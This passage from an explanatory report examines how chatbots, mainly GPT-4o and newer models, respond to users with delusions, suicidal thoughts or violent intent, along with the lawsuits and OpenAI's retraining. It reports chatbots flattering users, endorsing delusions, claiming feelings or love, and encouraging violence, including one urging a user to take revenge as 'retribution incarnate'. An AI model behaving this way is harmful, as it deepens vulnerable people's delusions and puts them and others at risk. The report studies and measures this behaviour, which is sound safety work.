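The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots acknowledged the anger or other feelings behind them in 59.6% of cases, but discouraged violence in only 16.7%, or about 14 messages.

The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17% of cases in the main text and 33.3% in a figure caption. The higher figure is probably right, because it roughly matches 28 of the 82 messages and the researchers repeat it in their later summary. The 17% looks like a slip, since that is the share of cases (14 of 82) in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

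If the 33.3% figure is correct, the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts about twice as often as they opposed them. They responded differently to suicidal thoughts, which they opposed far more often than they encouraged. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her. If he still wanted to burn them afterward, it told him to do it with her beside him, as "retribution incarnate".

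One likely reason for the difference is that developers have given chatbots a standard response to suicide, which includes recommending a crisis line. Chatbots have no equally familiar response to a man who says he will avenge his girlfriend. Because he has not asked for a weapon, the chatbot has no request to refuse and has to object to what he believes and wants.

Approval-seeking may also work differently when the possible victim is someone else. A suicidal user is often torn, so a chatbot can win approval by supporting the wish to live, but an angry user usually wants to hear that the other person deserves it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models tend to side with the user in everyday quarrels and mention the other party less often. In the girlfriend exchange, the chatbot had also accepted the delusion that made revenge seem justified, so opposing the violence would have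 meant contradicting what it had already said.

The data are too limited to show which of these explanations is right. Only two users wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones, so the contrast between violence and suicide may partly reflect differences between a few individuals. The labels for violence were also unreliable, as people confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging violence and 3 of 10 for discouraging it. False flags for encouragement would make the 33.3% too high, but false flags for discouragement would mean that the chatbots actually opposed fewer than 14 messages.

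The gap may not be limited to GPT-4o's replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these logs to other models, and every model tested discouraged violence less often than self-harm. But those tests draw on the same few users. OpenAI's human reviewers could also have acted on threats to other people without the chat logs showing it.

### What a sample chosen for harm can show

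The logs are strong evidence that these kinds of reply occurred in real conversations, over months and with several people. The users also gave details of what had happened to them that a log can't record. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, and Moore and colleagues say that interviews with many of their own participants support their findings from the logs. Their study had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes to compare with the logs or interviews.

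A rate from this sample is very weak evidence about chatbots in general, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide had no reason to join a support group for those harmed by one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of users in a crisis receive an encouraging reply, and that these users are ten times as likely as the others to be harmed and donate their logs. About 9% of the donors would then have received such a reply (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99)). So a figure near 10% in a sample like this one is compatible with a much lower rate among all users in a crisis.

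The sample also misses people at the other extreme. Someone who still believes in their discovery is unlikely to report it as harm, and most people who died could not hand over their logs. Milder cases are probably missing too. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the severe cases known to the public may be one end of a broader spectrum, which includes people who become preoccupied with ideas from a chatbot without being clinically ill.

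To fix this sampling problem, researchers would need logs from ordinary users and from people who went through a crisis without lasting harm, not just more volunteers from the same support group. The companies hold those logs. Moore and colleagues, whose work OpenAI supported with a gift and computing credits, ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful episodes with independent researchers. They also ask for borderline cases, in which a worrying conversation ended without any reported harm.

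## How newer models respond to the same conversations

GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages in the 19 users' logs, and OpenAI retired it in 2026. Four studies published that year tested how other models, most of them newer, handle similar conversations. The best models almost never encouraged self-harm or violence. They differed much more in how often they tried to prevent it, and even the safest praised users often.

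### Replaying real conversations

In August 2026 Moore and colleagues published DelusionEval, a test built from the logs of 18 of those users. It covers 16 chatbot behaviours. Five are forms of sycophancy, four are delusional (such as claiming to be sentient), and three concern the relationship with the user (such as declaring love). The other four are facilitating self-harm, discouraging self-harm, facilitating violence and discouraging violence.

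The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages. For each behaviour, they chose up to 50 stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown it, and checked them by hand. The tested model reads the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply and then discard it, so at the user's next message the model sees the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. Every model therefore responds to the same history, but its replies can't change the rest of the conversation.

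A judge model, GPT-5.1, decides whether each reply matches the behaviour in question, using the same scale and cutoffs as the study of the full logs. The result is the share of replies that match:

Sₐ = Σₕ Σᵤ s(a, h, u) ÷ Σₕ U(h)

Here a is the behaviour, h is a conversation history and u is one of the user's messages in it. The value of s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and U(h) is the number of replies scored in that history. For example, suppose a model matches in 6 of 10 replies in one history and none of 2 in another. Its score is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, because histories with more replies count for more.

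These scores do not estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use, since the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong. Comparing a new model with the original replies also overstates progress. When Moore and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o again, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies, against 85.4% for the original chatbots, most of which were also GPT-4o. A new reply will usually look better than one chosen for being bad, and the rerun also leaves out the app's system prompt and its memory of the user. The GPT-4o rerun is therefore the fairer baseline for judging newer models.

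### Encouraging harm and preventing it

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, facilitated harm in under 1% of its replies and discouraged it in 63.2%. GPT-4o, when rerun, facilitated harm in 6.7% and discouraged it in about 22%. GPT-5.4 was still sycophantic in about 21% of its replies, and 15.6% contained delusional content.

Both of those last figures combine very different behaviours. GPT-5.4 praised or encouraged the user in 61.7% of the replies scored for praise, but it dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs in only 0.2%. It used mystical themes in 41.1% of the relevant replies but endorsed a delusion in 1.2%. Some of the praise was harmless. A smaller version of the model, for example, got the maximum praise score for congratulating someone on 30 days of sobriety.

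Other replies are harder to defend. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 answered that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini told the same user that it had no feelings in the human sense. GPT-5.4 Nano, smaller still, answered "I love you" with "I love you too, baby."

The table gives the percentage of replies that matched each behaviour.

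| Model | Praised the user | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated self-harm | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 70.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 52.3 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
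| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 62.3 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 37.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 55.5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, discouraged self-harm in 5.7% of replies, the lowest rate of any model. It also praised users least and never facilitated self-harm, so a test that measured only flattery and dangerous help would rank it among the safest models. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, facilitated self-harm most often but discouraged it more often than GPT-4o did.

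Larger or newer models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 is larger and newer than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it facilitated violence more often and discouraged self-harm less often. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, but the rate fell sharply with GPT-5.4.

More reasoning before the reply didn't reliably help either. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning often justified its replies as fiction or role-play. When one user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception", the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story. It then told her that this was the mission it was born for.

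The harm figures come from few users. The parts of conversations used to test facilitation of self-harm came from five users and produced about 200 replies per model. Even if those replies were independent, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. GPT-5.4's 41-point lead over GPT-4o in discouraging harm is more certain (95% confidence interval 25 to 54), though only six users contributed conversations.

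A perfect score for discouraging harm would not be desirable, because the researchers scored replies to every user message in a stretch, including any that had moved on to another subject. Each behaviour also has its own set of conversations, so it is unclear from the scores whether GPT-5.4 flattered the same people it discouraged from harm. Scoring every reply for all 16 behaviours would answer that question.

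### What a longer history changes

To test the effect of context, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. With 350 messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They do not name the model beside these figures, but the 30.0% matches GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies without the extra messages.

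To separate the effect of length from a model's tendency to continue in the style of earlier replies, the researchers fitted the following equation:

match = α + β₁ × (added messages ÷ 100) + β₂ × (earlier share ÷ 0.1) + error

"Match" is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and "earlier share" is the fraction of previous chatbot messages that showed it. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when the earlier share stays the same. For every 100 more messages, replies were about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm, about 4 points more likely to contain delusional content and about 6 points more likely to show relationship behaviours. Facilitating harm did not measurably change, and sycophancy showed no clear effect.

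Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less protective but not measurably more likely to encourage harm. A developer who tested only whether the model gave out dangerous information in long chats could miss this decline.

Selection may explain part of the rise to 41.1%. The researchers kept only cases with all 350 earlier messages available, whereas the shorter baseline includes conversations that never ran that long. People who write hundreds of messages may differ from the rest, and their crises may be harder to recognise.

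### When context made models safer

Nicholls and colleagues found the opposite effect in two models. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe the world is a simulation. The team then sent five models a worrying new message after none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human coders rated each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

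GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was already 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 over those 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

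Different starting points may explain much of the conflict with DelusionEval. Without any history, Lee's message could come from a novelist or a philosopher, and 50 turns give the model evidence that he is ill. A model in DelusionEval can already have most of a 20-message stretch before the researchers add anything. The first few dozen messages may help a good model recognise danger, and the next few hundred may then weaken its response. Claude's small decline after 50 turns fits this, but it is only one model. Researchers could test the explanation by giving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same histories at many lengths.

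The two studies also used different material. Lee's conversation escalates steadily around one delusion, while a real log may digress into recipes and work emails. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply per model for each combination of message and history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes their study for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script, and not making the AI itself an object of the delusion. The last criticism is too strong, because Lee's chatbot takes a name and claims to have become conscious.

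A model can avoid one danger and still reinforce the belief behind it. When Lee proposed stopping his mood stabilisers, every model advised him to consult the prescriber. With the full history, however, GPT-4o accepted that the medicine dulled his perception of the simulation and offered to log the patterns he noticed without it. After 50 turns, Gemini told him to keep taking it because it protected his ability to catalogue "glitches". That advice might keep him on his medicine only until he found a reason within the delusion to stop.

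Nicholls and colleagues suggest that the advice to see a prescriber may come from specific training after bad publicity about such cases. Such training cannot explain GPT-4o's reply, because they tested the version from May 2024, a year before the screenshots about stopping medication. General training on medical questions is a more likely source.

Praise was a poor sign of danger in this study. It was uncommon, sometimes appeared in safe replies, and was missing from several of the worst ones. Taking Lee's premise for granted and building on it was more harmful.

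Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could abandon that premise even late in the conversation. Claude typically asked Lee to pause, said it was not the conscious being it had appeared to be, and apologised for earlier replies, which another model had written. It then urged him to contact someone. But in one reply to the full history, it told him that his awakening was real before warning him against recruiting followers.

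### When a delusion hides a crisis

Simulated users make comparisons cleaner because researchers can give the same person a delusion in one conversation and leave it out of another. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 invented people based on 40 reported cases. In each 16-turn conversation, the simulated user moved from casual talk through growing distress to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or violence. Unlike in DelusionEval, each tested model continued from its own earlier replies.

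Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their turns. The larger of two Llama models from Meta did so in 41%, and three smaller models, including one from Qwen, did so in 53 to 61%. Haiku's rate was lower than its 11.9% in DelusionEval. Here it had no earlier endorsements to contradict, which suggests that models can avoid a delusion more easily than they can reject one that another model has helped to build.

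The smaller models often stopped protecting users once a delusion was involved. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies when they were distressed but not delusional, and in 8.3% when they also had a delusion. The models did recognize the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it first, they rated it as at least moderate in most cases, with or without a delusion.

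Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that the failure develops as a model repeatedly accepts the user's premises. In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that left the user's premise unchallenged were correlated with fewer offers of help (−0.44). In ordinary distress conversations, the correlation was slightly positive. Validating emotions was correlated with fewer offers of help in both settings, so it does not explain the difference. The evidence is only correlational, but the hypothesis is consistent with what happened to Lee, and it identifies a form of sycophancy that counting compliments would miss.

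Asking a model to assess distress before replying helped only when the user was not delusional. It reduced the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their usual level, but for delusional users, a further factor of 2.69 left the odds almost unchanged (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97). Models confirmed significantly fewer delusions only when they checked for a delusion and also received guidance on how to respond.

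Even that remedy relies on a check that some models perform badly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and the smaller Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. Such false alarms may lead a chatbot to treat a frightened person as delusional.

Aquilina and colleagues did not test persecutory delusions like Stein-Erik Soelberg's. Their results do show that a model can respond well in this setting, since GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed a delusion and dismissed users' feelings less often than Claude Haiku did. The dismissiveness ratings are less reliable than the safety ratings because human judges often disagreed about them.

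### ChatGPT in the app

DelusionEval and the Lee study tested the models through an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. The ChatGPT app adds instructions and safeguards to the same models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

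In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, after weighting for severity. It also referred users to help more often as a conversation went on, while GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. This is further evidence that models don't have to become less careful as a conversation gets longer, at least over 20 turns.

Kirgis and colleagues weighted each instance of sycophantic behaviour from 1 to 3 by intensity, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives GPT-5's resulting average in the app as 0.78 per turn. That means at most 78 instances in 100 turns, and fewer if any were more than mild, so their conclusion that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn is somewhat too strong.

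GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. OpenAI had begun sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, so another model may have written some of the app replies attributed to GPT-4o. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API. API tests can therefore make a product look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

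The same API model also changed over time. In tests from mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by early October the ratio had reversed. Kirgis and colleagues warn that test results go out of date quickly. The timing suggests that they measured the effect of OpenAI's retraining, since the company compares its August model with one dated 3 October.

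### OpenAI's retraining and safety summaries

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes that retraining. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating ChatGPT's replies to people showing signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common, depending on the subject.

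OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores on deliberately difficult conversations, where 1 would mean that every reply met the company's standards.

| Subject | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health, including psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August model already did fairly well when users said they intended to harm themselves. It did far worse with delusions and attachment, where a good reply usually requires disagreeing with users or encouraging them to rely on other people. Retraining improved its replies most in these two areas.

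Outside clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging 39 to 52% fewer of the new model's replies undesirable compared with GPT-4o's. They agreed with one another in only 71 to 77% of cases, so the scores depend partly on who does the rating. OpenAI set the standards for its own estimates and did not publish how often replies in ordinary use fell short before the update.

OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm instructions, so it measures whether the model withholds dangerous help. In DelusionEval, the rate at which models helped with harm did not measurably increase as conversations grew longer, but they tried to prevent it less often. Both findings can be true, so OpenAI's figure does not show whether ChatGPT keeps trying to protect someone after several hundred messages.

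OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a safeguard for danger that emerges gradually. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can read them in later conversations, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. If a user discloses a suicide plan on Monday and asks an ambiguous practical question in a new chat on Wednesday, the note can change how ChatGPT interprets the question. Such notes might have connected Sewell Setzer's talk of coming home with what he had told other characters.

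In OpenAI's tests, the May 2026 updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI published no starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. If "improved by 50%" is a relative change, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

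Raters gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger until the summary expires. The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably not have recorded that Bowen Wan was reducing her epilepsy medicine, or that Allan Brooks's brother thought he was manic.

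### What companies report about newer models

OpenAI has since added harder tests. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes mental-health benchmarks with simulated users and, for the first time, separate tests for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes self-harm and violence tests in which usually no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains on all of them. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with teenagers in all six categories tested, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and one of the largest gains was in conversations about eating disorders.

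OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. If independent tests confirm both results, the model has become more careful with people in danger without becoming more restrictive for everyone else. But OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so a newer model could be expected to score better on them, as GPT-4o did when Moore and colleagues ran it a second time.

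Anthropic measures encouragement of delusions separately and treats it as an extreme form of sycophancy. Nicholls and colleagues write that the company reported marked improvement on this measure with Claude Opus 4.5, and their own results support that claim. They write that Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead. When given Lee's full history, Gemini 3 Pro told him not to describe the details of his "awakening" to his psychiatrist.

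## What the lawsuits must prove and how common the harm is

Tests of newer models measure what a chatbot writes to someone in danger, but a family that sues OpenAI must also show that the company sold a defective product or broke a legal duty, and that this caused the injury or death. By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was overseeing 33 such suits, but the reported rulings were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any death.

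### Sycophancy as a product defect

The Raines' suit is typical. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC brings strict product liability and negligence claims, each for both design defect and failure to warn. It also brings wrongful-death claims.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How sycophancy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | ChatGPT is a product, and a defect in its design caused the injury | It is the defect |
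| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the injury | It is the undisclosed risk |
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | It is a hazard that careful testing would have found |
| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused a death | It has no separate role |

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions. California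 courts also let plaintiffs argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and the two sides then usually dispute whether a safer design was feasible.

In a memorandum reproduced with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers who asked for the first eight cases to be handled together named the features they consider defective. These include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

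Calling sycophancy a design feature can help plaintiffs legally. The judge in the Character.AI case allowed claims about an app's design but not about ideas themselves. Lawyers can also attack a general tendency without asking a jury to condemn a particular sentence. But they still have to connect that tendency to the replies at issue, and some of the worst alleged replies to Adam Raine, such as the technical assessment of his preparations, do not look like flattery.

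A failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew and when. The company had been training its models to respond to suicidal users since early 2023, but Altman received the strange emails about ChatGPT explaining the universe in March 2025. Plaintiffs may find it easier to prove that OpenAI knew early about the danger to suicidal users than about the danger to delusional ones. They also have to show that a warning would have helped. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, some users who knew that chatbots flatter still became certain of something false, so OpenAI could argue that a warning would have changed little. Plaintiffs could use the same result to argue that the company needed to change the design.

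OpenAI's admission that none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy is useful evidence for a negligence claim, particularly since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. But the admission concerned an update released after Raine's death, so his parents will need evidence about the earlier version of GPT-4o.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the lawyers' breakdown of the first eight cases and warns that it is partisan. Five cases involve deaths, including those of two minors. Four plead negligence per se, which treats breaking a law meant to protect people as negligence. The lawyers' memorandum cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on helping or encouraging a suicide. The suicide law fits sycophancy poorly because it covers deliberate acts, and OpenAI has described its April 2025 model's flattery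 as an unintended result of training.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict-liability claims could fail, because product-liability law does not generally cover services. Judges have disagreed about this in social-media cases. In 2023 a California judge held that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature of several platforms separately. A company that provides a service can still be negligent, so National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes too far in predicting that a win for OpenAI on this question would decide the cases.

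Design claims are also hard to prove because engineers can't trace a chatbot's reply to a particular line of code. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative system produces certain words rather than others. This matters less if the company already had a version that behaved better. OpenAI restored an earlier model within days in April 2025, which is good evidence that a less flattering design was feasible then. GPT-5.4's low rate of endorsing delusions is weaker evidence, since OpenAI may not have known how to build such a model in 2024.

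OpenAI could also invoke free speech. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to accept that defence at an early stage, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported as a rejection. OpenAI could also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content, but this suits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies.

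Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported that OpenAI cited "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT and a clause limiting its liability in the Raine case. Adam's age weakens the defense based on the clause, because minors in California can generally cancel contracts. The unauthorized-use defense is stronger when a user deliberately worked around a safeguard. But manufacturers usually have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI itself estimates how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

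A chatbot company has a stronger defence that it could not foresee the harm when a user attacks someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Adam Raine, by contrast, told ChatGPT what he intended. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI legally knows what a user tells ChatGPT if no one at the company has read it.

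### Causation and earlier illness

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and it points to the suicidal thoughts he reported having before he used the chatbot. OpenAI has said its response to the lawsuit includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances.

A claim can succeed even if the person was already ill. A defendant generally cannot escape liability because the person it injured was unusually vulnerable, and California law requires only that the defendant's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, even if other causes contributed. But earlier illness makes it harder to show that the person would otherwise have lived. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions.

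Soelberg's estate alleges that the killings would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He had been unwell since 2018 but, as far as published accounts show, had not tried to kill his mother before. That is some evidence that something changed in 2025, but an illness can get worse without a chatbot. The missing chat history and his medical records would be better evidence.

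Causation may be easier to argue for a user with no known illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations in which he came to see life as suffering and death as freedom. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports further allegations that ChatGPT romanticized ancient Stoics' deaths after he expressed suicidal thoughts, and later helped him schedule posts to appear after he died.

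These are one side's allegations, and a teenager can hide distress from his family and the police. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Alternatively, Mathias may already have been becoming depressed and found words for it in philosophy. The full chats could help show which explanation is right, especially if they reveal who first connected philosophy with dying. Habib died six months after the retraining that OpenAI credits with large improvements, so his case could also test the extent of those improvements.

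OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company wrote that these cases involve many circumstances that initial filings often leave out.

### What judges have decided so far

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve California cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. They include suits brought by the Raines, Allan Brooks, Zane Shamblin's parents and Austin Gordon's mother. Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and motions for all the cases, though each remains separate. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but he made no finding about ChatGPT's design or its effect on anyone.

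Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he approved the team of lawyers leading the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft. The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December and described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question.

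The 13 April 2026 ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal suit by Soelberg's estate, was also procedural. OpenAI had asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because a state court was already handling the suit by Adams's estate. Federal judges may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve the whole federal one. He did not decide whether the estate's allegations were true.

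His reasoning matters for causation, however. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI may also have known different things about the two risks. A jury could therefore hold the company responsible for one death but not the other, even though both followed the same conversations.

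Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four more suits on 14 October, including Habib's, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis and are recovering. A proposed class action filed on 13 October concerns the collection of children's data and would not require proof that a conversation made anyone ill. Bowen Wan's parents sued on 27 October.

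The attorneys general of eight states also sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own states, but they share lawyers, and their complaints have large passages of text in common. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida's attorney general had sued in June under that state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

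Causation is the hardest question in the private suits, but the states may win theirs without resolving it. Consumer-protection laws generally let a state seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the claims caused a particular death. The states will still need evidence for their allegation about motive, because flattery can also be an unintended result of training.

California's attorney general filed another suit on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, it alleges that an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was foreseeable because OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Proving that claim would establish little about harm from chatbot conversations.

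### What OpenAI's weekly estimates count

The lawsuits cannot show how common harm is, because people sue only when something has gone badly wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates covering all ChatGPT users. The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users, which is between the 700 million the company reported in August 2025 and the 900 million in February 2026.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
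|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, the calculation is 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. With 700 million users the result would be 1.05 million, and with 900 million, 1.35 million. Adding the three rows could count the same person more than once. A weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly one, because many of the same people may return every week.

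OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that a system for finding rare conversations has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.025% of everyone else, it will flag about 0.07% of users (0.045% + 0.025%), more than a third of them wrongly. A system that misses many real cases would instead underestimate the rate.

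Even with perfect detection, the 1.2 million figure would count people in distress rather than people ChatGPT harmed. It would include someone who had planned a suicide before opening the app and whom ChatGPT persuaded to phone a friend, as well as someone whose plan ChatGPT encouraged. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users regardless of its effect on them.

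OpenAI did not publish the share of these conversations that ChatGPT handled badly, which is needed to estimate how many people received a dangerous reply. If ChatGPT had failed 1% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would have received at least one bad reply, and the 65% reduction that OpenAI reports from its retraining would leave 4,200. If it had failed 10%, 42,000 would remain. Some of these replies might have been fatal, though others would have done no lasting damage.

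The categories also leave out some of the harm in the lawsuits. Someone can ask for help reducing an epilepsy medicine or combining drugs without showing signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or attachment, so the estimates might not have counted Wan or Sam Nelson.

### Evidence from patients and a clinical trial

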